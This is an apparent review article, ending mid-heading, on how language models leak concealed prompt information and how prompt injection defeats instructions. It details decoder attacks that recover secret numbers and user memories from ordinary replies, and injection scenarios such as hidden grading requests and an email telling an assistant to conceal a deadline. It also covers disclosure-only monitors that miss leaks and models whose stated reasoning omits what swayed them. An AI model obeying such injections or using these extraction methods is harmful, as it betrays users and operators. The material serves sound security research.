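Models' answers drift toward whatever is in the prompt, even when nobody has asked the models to hide it. Beeker, in *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information*, traces the term "semantic leakage" to a paper on whether liking yellow implies driving a school bus. *Guilt by Association* (2026) found that the drift barely changes when the prompt attributes the irrelevant fact to someone other than the person in the question.

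An instruction such as "do not mention knives" also puts the word "knives" into the context. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) tested such instructions on Llama-3.1-8B. The model mentioned the concept in 10% of its answers when the prompt didn't name it, and never when told not to mention it, but the instruction moved its answers slightly closer to the concept in meaning. Simple classifiers could still detect the concept in the model's internal states, though overall less strongly than when the prompt asked for it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) reports a stronger effect, in which the forbidden concept becomes more accessible right after the instruction, and more so when longer or related text follows.

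A concept can be present inside a model without reaching the output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to copy a given sentence without thinking about an unrelated word. Most still represented the word above baseline. The representation faded to baseline by the final layer in Claude Opus 4.1 but persisted in the older Claude 3 models. Copying a sentence leaves a model almost no choice of words, so the result doesn't show that the unrelated word would stay out of a story the model wrote.

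### Guessing a number from ordinary answers

The fall from 10% to zero in the knife-style experiments is itself a trace, because a word that normally appears occasionally has disappeared. Fairoze and colleagues studied this kind of trace with numbers, which are easier to count than themes.

Researchers have set this problem up as a game. A deployed model has a random number in its system prompt and an instruction to keep it private. The player can't see the prompt and may not ask for the number, but can send ordinary requests, such as one for 20 random two-digit numbers. After reading the replies, the player guesses the private number.

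The player prepares by querying the same model through its public interface, with known numbers in the system prompt. Fairoze and colleagues sampled 1,000 secrets, collected ten replies to each request, and trained a small language model, the decoder, to predict the secret from the replies. For two-digit secrets, the full preparation cost $134 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $7 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The player has to prepare only once per model, and the company running the deployment sees none of this preparation.

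The eight models in the study refused all 160 direct requests for the secret. But for two of them, the decoder recovered 100% of two-digit secrets, compared with 1% for guessing. For Opus 4.6, it recovered 82% of four-digit secrets, compared with 0.01% for guessing. Decoders trained on shuffled secrets did no better than chance, so the training procedure didn't create the result.

These are the best results across several request types and decoders. For two-digit secrets, the decoder had also been trained on every test number. This makes the task easier, but it is realistic because a real attacker could try all 100 numbers. For four-digit secrets, the decoder had been trained on almost none of the test numbers, so it had to learn how secrets affect replies in general.

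The decoder could recover almost nothing about the secret from two of the models' replies. With no information about a two-digit secret, the uncertainty is 6.64 bits. After the decoder read the replies, 6.62 bits remained for GPT-5.4 nano and 6.52 for Grok 4.1 Fast, and training it on more data didn't help.

The player has to know how many digits the secret has, because a decoder built for four-digit numbers can't output a six-digit number. The player must also know which model is answering, although decoders built for one leaky model partly worked on others.

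### How avoiding a number identifies it

Fairoze and colleagues call their explanation "suppression." Suppose a model would normally choose evenly among the 100 values from 00 to 99, but never writes 42 because that is the secret it was told to conceal. In a list of 20 numbers, the absence of 42 isn't unusual, because about 80 other values are missing too. In a list of 1,000, each of the other values appears about ten times, while 42 never appears. A given unprotected value would be missing by chance from only about one in 25,000 lists of that length.

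Real models don't choose evenly, so a missing number is informative only in comparison with how often the model usually writes it. The decoder learns this during the preparation. The researchers measure suppression as one minus the ratio of the secret's actual frequency to its chance frequency:

```
suppression = 1 − P(model writes the secret) / P(chance)
```

A value of 1 means the model never writes the secret, and 0 means it writes the secret as often as expected by chance. GPT-5.4 scored 0.69 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.63.

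Avoiding the exact number can't be the whole explanation. The decoder identified the first digit of Gemini 3.1 Pro's eight-digit secrets every time, yet nobody could notice that one value in 100 million was missing. The model must be changing how often it writes some much larger group of numbers, perhaps all those that start with the same digit.

The best evidence for suppression comes from contexts that held several numbers of the same length. The decoder recovered the protected number at rates far above chance in four of six models, but recovered the unprotected ones only at chance in all six. Opus wrote the protected number 2 to 11 times less often than the others, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote it. A number therefore seems to leak in this way only when an instruction singles it out for protection. Placing the secret among other material also stopped the leak in some models. When the secret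 was one line of a memory file that also held six other numbers, recovery fell from 49% to 1% for GPT-5.4 but stayed at about 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Models that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models. This mostly reflects a gap between models that do both and models that do neither. Among the three leakiest, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero, and Opus leaked more than GPT-5.4 while suppressing less. The correlation can't establish the mechanism, since some other difference between the models could cause both suppression and leakage.

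Training a model to follow instructions may increase the leak. In the open model OLMo-3-32B-Think, the decoder's remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret fell from 2.91 bits before this training to 1.37 bits after.

### When stronger wording leaks more

If suppression causes the leak, a more forceful instruction should make it worse. Fairoze and colleagues tested this by changing the instruction's wording while using a decoder they had trained only on the default instruction. The table shows the share of digits the decoder got right, where guessing gives 0.100.

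| Model | One line: "Keep it private" | Default instruction | Long formal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.054 | 0.433 | 0.643 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.170 | 0.420 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.695 | 0.703 | 0.683 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.058 |

The long policy forbade the model to output, paraphrase, encode or transform the secret number, but for Opus it made the number much easier to recover than the default did. The low scores under the one-line instruction are less certain, because those replies might carry a different trace that the decoder wasn't trained to detect. Such a mismatch between training and test should lower the decoder's score, so it doesn't explain the higher score under the long policy. Each figure comes from a single run with ten test secrets, so the exact values could easily change.

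Stricter wording reduced leakage in an experiment by Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*. They put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and asked for ten random even numbers. A reader with the model's weights could insert each candidate PIN into the prompt and compute how probable the observed list would then be. The reader chose among four PINs and no PIN, so chance accuracy was 20%. It was right 79% of the time under a plain instruction not to reveal the password. Accuracy fell to 60% when the prompt said not to let the password affect the numbers, to 50% when it said to act as if no password existed, and to 44% when it warned of an audit for leaks.

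The two results are compatible if the models leak in opposite directions. About 2% of Qwen's lists contained the exact PIN. A list of ten random even numbers would include a given even PIN about 0.2% of the time and would never include an odd one, and three of the four PINs were odd. Qwen may therefore have been listing its secret more often than chance, and a stricter instruction would then bring it closer to chance. Opus was already avoiding its number, and a stricter instruction made it do so more. A builder would have to measure a given model to know which way it leaks.

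### Why stories reveal words but hardly reveal digits

The studies seem to disagree about open-ended writing. Holtzman and West found the strongest leaks there, but Fairoze and colleagues detected no leak of two-digit numbers in creative paragraphs, recipes or quizzes from any model. Nearly all the leakage they detected came from requests for lists and tables of numbers.

A secret shows in a model's output when the model has many free choices and the secret is relevant to them. A story needs a setting, an occupation and some objects, and "lighthouse" is relevant to all of these, while the number 42 has no bearing on whether the story takes place at sea. In a list of random numbers, every choice is a number, so a secret number affects all of them. Neither study detected the secret in tasks that left the model little freedom. When Bhardwaj and colleagues limited the list to numbers from 1 to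 10, Qwen produced nearly the same list every time, and their reader's accuracy fell to chance.

A builder can judge the risk of a leak partly from the component's output format. A component that returns only "accept" or "reject" has little room to reveal a secret word, but a secret that is relevant to the verdict, such as an earlier score, can still influence it.

However, a secret's relevance to a reply isn't always obvious. Fairoze and colleagues also gave models a single-digit secret and 178 requests that real users had sent to chatbots. They deleted every digit from the replies before decoding them. A decoder using the meaning of the remaining text identified Opus's digit 61% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, response length alone was enough to identify the digit 41% of the time. This test was easier because there were only ten possible secrets and the decoder had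 seen all of them in training, but it shows that a secret digit can affect more than the other digits in a reply.

### Monitors that look only for disclosure

A common safeguard is a second model that reads each output and blocks it if it states the secret. Such a monitor would have allowed every story in the first study, because none contained the secret word. Holtzman and West illustrate the problem with a financial assistant that is told in its prompt not to mention that its company is short of capital, but uses phrases such as "running out of money" in a report on an unrelated subject.

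Fairoze and colleagues compared a monitor of this kind with a trained decoder, using the personal memories that chatbots store about their users. They gave Opus 4.6 random subsets of one user's memories along with routine writing tasks. The monitor and the decoder each had to decide whether a particular memory had been in the context. The score was the rate of yes answers when the memory was present minus the rate when it was absent, so guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. The monitor, which looked for explicit repetition, scored 0.058, and the decoder scored 0.319.

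In one email about changes in productivity, Opus wrote that the user had taken four days of leave for court, and both readers detected this. The context also held a memory that the user had read two books about adoption. The email never mentioned the books, but the decoder still inferred that the memory was in the context. A score of 0.319 is far from reliable, and the test covered only one user.

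An attacker who can add text to the context can do far more. Fairoze and colleagues recovered complete Social Security numbers this way from agents running on two leading models.

### Evidence from other models

Bhardwaj and colleagues provide the closest thing to an independent replication. They removed every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number one digit away from it. From about 20 of the remaining lists, they recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, where each PIN had 10,000 possible values. Two other small models, Phi-3.5-Mini and OLMo-2-7B, also leaked the PIN, but less than Qwen did. The method requires the weights of the model that wrote the text, and other models were much worse at recovering PINs from Qwen's lists, so it doesn't directly apply to a commercial model whose weights aren't available.

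*Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports success rates of up to 80% against models that accept both images and text. The attacks use only harmless questions and a weaker stand-in model to interpret the answers.

Nobody appears to have repeated either of the main experiments on the leading models released since, and the percentages for newer models could be much higher or lower. Exact repeats on the original models are also becoming difficult. In May 2026, xAI retired two of the Grok versions that Fairoze and colleagues had tested, and it now silently redirects requests for them to another model.

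## What happens when a model is told to disregard something it knows

A model that must disregard information, as component B must disregard A's score, has to make the decision it would have made without that information, which demands more than keeping it secret. In experiments, instructions to disregard information usually reduce its influence, sometimes to an undetectable level, but occasionally increase it.

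### How far an earlier score moves a grade

Kapetanovic and colleagues attempted 192,000 gradings of 20 fixed texts and got 185,271 usable scores. Each of the eight models graded every text without metadata, with only a revision note, and with the full metadata block that includes the random failing score. The table compares the scores given with the full block to those given without metadata.

| Model | Change in average score (0–5 scale) | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate |
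|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 points |
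| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 points |

Scores fell for seven of the eight models by more than the choice of texts would explain, though only barely for two of them. A small change in score can change many decisions if the scores lie close to the pass mark. Gemma's average score fell by only 0.072, but its acceptance rate fell by 5.7 percentage points. The two increases in acceptance are within the margin of error. Scores for code reviews changed least, by 0.047 on average, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers.

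The judges may have been acting reasonably, because nobody told them that the earlier score was random, and a real failing grade would be some evidence about a text. But a builder who wants an independent second opinion doesn't want B to use that evidence.

The drop can't be attributed to the score alone, because the full block also adds an attempt number and changes the layout. Isolating the score's effect would require an otherwise identical block with an irrelevant number in place of the score.

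### A warning that failed on one task and worked on another

Kapetanovic and colleagues then added a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes, which ended with "Metadata MUST NOT influence your judgment." They first tested the warning together with an instruction to analyze each criterion step by step before scoring, using GPT-4.1 on a single summary.

| Added instruction | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Shift | Change in grade per extra point of earlier score |
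|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | +0.267 |
| Disregard the metadata | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |
| Analyze step by step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | +0.506 |

The warning changed how GPT-4.1 responded to the earlier score but didn't shrink the shift. Without the warning, raising the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 raised GPT-4.1's grade by about 0.8 points. With the warning, the grade no longer followed the earlier score, but the block still lowered the summary's grade by almost half a point, whatever score it contained. GPT-4.1 may have been reacting to the statement that the text had failed before, to the attempt number, or to the presence of any score at all.

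The warning also raised the grade when there was no metadata to disregard, from the original 4.245 to 4.500. The grade of 4.043, given with both the warning and the metadata block, should therefore be compared with 4.500. Comparing it with 4.245 would make it look as if the warning had halved the problem.

The second test measured GPT-4.1's accuracy on human-labelled messages from a company's compliance system, which sorts marketing campaigns into three categories. The researchers took 219 messages that an earlier classifier had labelled correctly and put a wrong label in the metadata. Accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.43% both with and without the wrong label.

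The estimated loss under the warning is therefore zero, with a 95% interval from a loss of 5.02 points to a gain of 4.58. GPT-4.1 got 163 messages right without the metadata, but switched to the wrong label on seven of them when the metadata suggested it. Since the total stayed at 163, it must have switched from wrong to right on at least seven others. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Without the warning, it switched to the suggested label on 17 of the 167 messages it had gotten right.

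The warning had less effect on 222 other messages that the earlier classifier had labelled wrongly, where the metadata contained the classifier's actual mistake. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes without the metadata and 11.3% with it. When the warning was added, it corrected 29.7% without the metadata and 22.5% with it, still a drop of about seven points. A real classifier's mistake may mislead a model more than a wrong label that the experimenters picked at random.

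The failure on the summary and the success on the 219 messages are compatible. A grade on a continuous scale can register a slight influence, whereas a choice among three categories changes only if the influence is strong enough. The first test also made 500 calls per instruction on one text, which measures the shift for that text precisely but provides little information about other texts. The second covered many messages, with a wider margin of error. Both used only GPT-4.1, so neither result shows what the same warning would do in another model.

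### Ignoring an applicant's race and gender

Instructions to ignore demographic details work well in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models one of four instructions against bias and résumés that differed only in the applicant's apparent race or gender. In the basic version of the test, the open models' interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by less than about two percentage points.

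The researchers then kept the instructions and added the employer's name, location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The difference for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black applicants, and three leading commercial models showed differences of 6 to 9 points. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the difference, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. None of these additions mentioned the applicant, so a builder would have had little reason to expect them to undo the instruction.

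Comparing groups can also miss part of the influence. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared each answer with the same model's "blind" answer, given when the prompt omitted race and gender. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender to make 520 prompts. The table shows the average distance from the blind answers, in log-odds of a "yes". A change of 1.34 in log-odds would turn a 50% chance into 79%.

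| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only a redacted copy, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced the differences between groups, but every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. This can happen if an instruction pushes the answers for all groups in the same direction, and both models did become more likely to say yes when told to ignore race and gender.

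The distances probably overstate the practical harm, because a large change in log-odds hardly matters when the model is already almost certain. Some of the change may also come from the added sentence itself, as it did when the warning raised GPT-4.1's grade for a summary without metadata. Still, a model asked to answer as if it didn't know an applicant's race may not give the same answer it would have given without knowing.

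The last row of the table describes a setup close to what many builders use. The model received the full description, then a redacted version with a request to imagine that it had never seen the first. This removed any detectable difference between groups, but the answers stayed far from the blind ones.

Christian and Mazor also sent the redacted description to a separate call with no history and showed the original model the resulting verdict. The model mostly adopted it, and its answers were closer to the blind ones than its answers with no instruction had been. When the models had to write the redacted prompts themselves, they often left clues in. GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33% of its calls under the "ignore" instruction, and Qwen in 78%.

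An instruction to disregard something can make a model overcorrect, much as the models that tried hardest to hide a secret word steered conspicuously away from it. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 chose sides in disputes between the user and another person, and it favoured the user by 9.34 on the log-odds scale. When told not to favour the user just for being the one asking, it favoured the other person by 5.94.

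### A false verdict that the judge could check

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges that can check the evidence themselves resist a misleading note. Four models judged whether another AI agent had completed a task, and they could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers added a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a confident verdict, which was always the opposite of the judge's own verdict without the note.

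The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. In one case, the agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database, and according to the note, an expert had found the work incomplete. Whether or not it was given the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but it failed the agent only when given the note.

A note with a stated conclusion had much more effect on the judge than one with a request to check for a problem. A note that named a source without stating a conclusion had about the same effect as irrelevant text of equal length, so the conclusion itself seems to cause the change. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not compare their metadata with irrelevant text in this way.

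Extra checking did not keep the two Claude judges from changing correct verdicts. They did so somewhat more often in runs where they took more steps, though this may be because difficult cases need more steps and also make the judges easier to sway.

Brown and colleagues added one line telling the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the line cut harmful changes from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the rate at which the note corrected a wrong verdict from 30% to 12%. The researchers consider the second reduction a drawback. For a builder who wants an independent verdict, both reductions are improvements, because a helpful change also shows that the note influenced the judge. The researchers knew what kind of note the judge would see when they wrote the line, so it may work less well against influences that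 nobody anticipated.

### Labels that name an author

Even a label of a few words can influence an LLM judge. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story ingredients that models had chosen from a common list. The sets contained no text in any model's own style. On a seven-point scale, the same set scored 0.43 points higher when labeled "your own selection" than when labeled "another language model". The scores showed no detectable difference based on who had actually chosen the set.

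The labels also affected ratings of research proposals. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1. Chae and colleagues did not test an instruction to ignore the label. Their result is relevant to any judge that grades text from earlier in its own conversation, because the chat format marks that text as the model's own reply. Whether this marking has the same effect as an explicit label remains untested.

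### Forecasting as if the outcome were unknown

The information in these experiments was in the prompt, and a program could have left it out. A model may also be told to disregard something it learned in training. Researchers often test a model's forecasting by asking about past events, because they can score the answers immediately. But the model may have read about the outcome, so they tell it to use only information available before some earlier date.

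In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. Around 200 of the questions had been settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and about 275 were settled after the latest. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

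The models did much better on the older questions than on the ones whose outcomes they couldn't know. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023 closed 48% of that gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data covers elections and wars heavily.

Partial recall can improve a score a great deal. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model the recalled outcome as a pull on the forecast, where w is the strength of the pull:

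```
forecast    = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome
Brier score = (1 − w)² × honest Brier score
```

Suppose an event happened, and without recalling it the model would have given it a 50% chance, for a Brier score of 0.25. If recall moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 75%, the score falls to 0.0625, which is three quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0. An instruction therefore has to suppress nearly all of the recall before the score fairly measures forecasting.

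Instructions to disregard information work better when a question asks for that information directly. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that giving models a false cutoff date changed their answers as intended for about 82.5% of factual questions, such as who was president. The rate fell to 19.2% when the later event affected the answer only indirectly. For example, a model told its cutoff is 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them.

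On these indirect questions, models trained to reason at length did much better, with success rates of about 70% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50% for OpenAI's o3. Li and colleagues found the opposite in forecasting, where their three reasoning models had a larger remaining gap than the other six (0.086 against 0.064 when answering directly). The tests measure different abilities. A model can use its forbidden knowledge of the pandemic to work out what someone without it would have said about the Olympics, but a forecast has no such obvious answer to reconstruct.

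### Were the later questions simply harder?

To check whether a gap between older and newer questions might reflect difficulty, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, all settled in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ran to about the end of that year, while GPT-5.1's ended in September. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. If the questions had been easy, both should have done well. DeepSeek isn't a better forecaster in general, since on questions that neither model could have seen answered, it scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21. Human forecasters also found the two sets of questions in the main experiment about equally hard, with scores of 0.232 and 0.243.

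Besides difficulty, background knowledge is another possible explanation. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions settled after their training data ended. Four still did better on the earlier of these questions, even though none could have remembered the answers. A model knows more about the background to events soon after its cutoff than to later ones, and this looks like leakage when researchers compare scores over time. It may account for part of the gap that Li and colleagues measured. If so, the instruction closed more than 48% of the part due to remembered outcomes.

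The same doubt applies to the comparison of DeepSeek with GPT-5.1, because DeepSeek's training data also included the autumn's news. That news would have helped it forecast a December event even if the data didn't include the outcome. But the instruction excluded everything after January 1, 2023, so either way DeepSeek was using information it had been told to disregard.

Scores worsened abruptly at each model's own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. This is better evidence that the models remembered outcomes, because background knowledge should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes stops where the training data ends. However, Zhang and Stadie looked for such jumps in other models, and in five that had seemed to leak, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested, so the size of the problem varies.

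### Knowledge that routing cannot remove

No change to the routing could have kept information about 2024 from DeepSeek, because that information was in its weights, which every call uses. Similarly, if component B's training data included the report and published reviews of it, those reviews could influence B even if its context contained only the rubric and the text.

A researcher can avoid the problem by asking only about events after the model's training ended, or by using an older model, though the older model's knowledge will be more out of date. Training may also help. *TEMPO* (2026) treats the problem as one of how models use what they know, and trains them to rely only on evidence from before a given date without making them forget later facts. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that date instructions fail because models can't reliably date their own knowledge. Its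 method has a program check the claims behind a forecast and pass on only the verified ones. If a language model then makes the final forecast, its weights still contain the outcome.

Routing also doesn't determine how a component reasons about the information it receives. In *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir divided the clues of a logic puzzle among three agents. Each agent was restricted to one kind of reasoning, such as working out which houses are next to each other, and a language model decided which agent to ask next. When the agents were language models, the system solved the puzzle, but the agents ruled out four possibilities that their own clues didn't exclude. When the clues were in logical notation, they did so 12 times. When ordinary logic programs filled the same roles, they never did this, and the system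 got stuck.

Osama and colleagues suggest that reasoning leaked across the agents' roles. But each agent had only its own clues and a shared record of progress, so an unsupported step could equally have been a mistake or a lucky guess. With one small puzzle, they can't distinguish these explanations. The final answer was correct and showed no sign that any agent had overstepped its role.

### Reasoning that never mentions the information

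Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a builder might check it for signs that B used the earlier score. Li and colleagues ran an automated check on the reasoning in their forecasting experiment, looking for references to anything after the cutoff date. It found none in 98.8% of the reasoning models' traces and 98.2% of the other models' traces, yet the reasoning models had the larger gap. The check agreed with human reviewers in 94% of a small sample, so it probably didn't miss many explicit references.

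In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would reach a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It suggested starting from a 10% to 20% chance, based on past wars, and then forecast 4%. No ceasefire happened. A careful forecaster could have reached 4% without knowing the outcome, so a reader can't tell from the reasoning whether the model remembered it.

Karvonen and Marks checked this more directly by changing the applicant's apparent race or gender and running the model again. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed its decision on 63 résumés without mentioning race or gender in its reasoning for any of them. Some of the reversals may have been due to chance, but interview rates differed by 10 to 11 points overall. Most résumés contain both strengths and weaknesses, so the model could give plausible reasons for either decision.

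A model's account of its decision is another output generated from the same context and weights. If the account doesn't mention the score, that doesn't show that the score had no effect. The instruction to disregard the score would also lead a compliant-sounding model to write "I disregarded the earlier score", whether or not the score had affected its grade.

Reading a model's reasoning can show that it used information it was told to disregard, but the information may still have influenced the answer even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash cited ratifications by Turkey and Hungary that it was supposed not to know about. In most of the harmful changes that Brown and colleagues found in the Claude judges, the judge wrote down the correct conclusion and then reversed it to match the expert's claim.

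Rerunning the model with different information can reveal such influence only when the information is in the context. Testing knowledge in the weights the same way would require retraining the model, so Li and colleagues had to compare different questions and different models.

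## Instructions under attack from text in the context

In most of the experiments so far, nobody wrote text specifically to defeat the instruction. But suppose component B scores a report whose author, knowing a model will grade it, has added a line in white type asking automated reviewers for a 5. If B obeys the line instead of only judging the report, the author has carried out a prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction hidden in text it should only have read. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) mentions research papers with hidden lines of this kind.

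The author could also add a sentence saying that the rule about prior scores no longer applies. This might work if A's score is in B's context, but if code has kept the score out, no wording in the report can make B use it. Routing doesn't keep the request for a 5 from B, though, because B has to read the report.

Injections can do more harm when a model can act. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant complies, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

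### Reliability and security

An instruction's reliability is how often a component follows it on ordinary inputs, but its security depends on whether the component still follows it on the worst input an attacker can find. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a monitor correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%.

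Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time:

```
1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 = 0.63
```

Real attempts aren't independent, because some situations are harder to attack than others. VentureBeat cites the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report of the model's test results. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, the second figure would have been almost 100%. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so a result from one setting is weak evidence about another.

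### Ranking, marking and screening text

Developers train models to rank the text they receive. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, the instruction hierarchy, in which the builder's messages rank above the user's, and the user's rank above tool results such as web pages. The model itself has to apply this ranking, and when instructions conflict, it should follow the higher-ranking one. If B's rubric is in the system prompt and the report arrives as a tool result, B should ignore the request in the report for a 5.

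A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks may learn to resist only those attacks. OpenAI therefore trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a varied group of defending models that were training at the same time. The attacker edits one tool result or a few files, tests versions of its attack on a defender and submits the best one. It earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it gains nothing by refusing everything. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

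One type of attack imitates the model's own reasoning, exploiting the weakness found in the role-tag experiments, where writing style mattered more than the official tags. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had already trained to follow the hierarchy, resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% on whole categories of attacks and tasks left out of its training. Wallace and colleagues say robustness "remains far from solved".

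Builders can also mark untrusted text themselves, for example with special delimiters, and tell the model not to follow any instructions inside it. This method is called spotlighting. In prompt sandwiching, they repeat the user's request after the untrusted text. A third approach is a classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those that look like attacks. Google combines classifiers with training and asks users to confirm certain actions.

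### Tests in which the attacker adapts

Many of these defences did well against fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 of them with attackers that revised their text after seeing how the defence responded. Against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, attack success rose from about 1% to over 95%. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. The attackers beat three of four classifiers more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. They could see the classifiers' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not be able to see. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks.

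Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this kind because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But GPT-Red later outperformed the participants on the competition's scenarios, so the results reflect only the attacks those participants found.

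Newer models largely resist these human-written attacks. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in the competition's dataset. According to The Decoder, attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

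In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether stronger attackers could still succeed. They gave 16 copies of Gemini 4 Argon up to 20 attempts each on every scenario. The copies shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the defending model resisted every attempt.

| Defending model | Up to 150 attempts | Up to 320 attempts |
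|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a pulse reading while the model was booking a tutoring session. The test therefore measures whether a model obeys stray instructions when there is no harm to recognise. Models might resist more often if the action were dangerous. The researchers also turned off the defences that Google runs outside the Gemini models, and they didn't test any models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

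When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario. A test with only that attacker would have made Argon look completely secure.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attack on nine defence setups, some guarding secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in application code that checked each response before delivery let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But such a filter can stop only the disclosures it recognises, and models can also leak secrets through less obvious patterns in their replies.

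### The argument for enforcement outside the model

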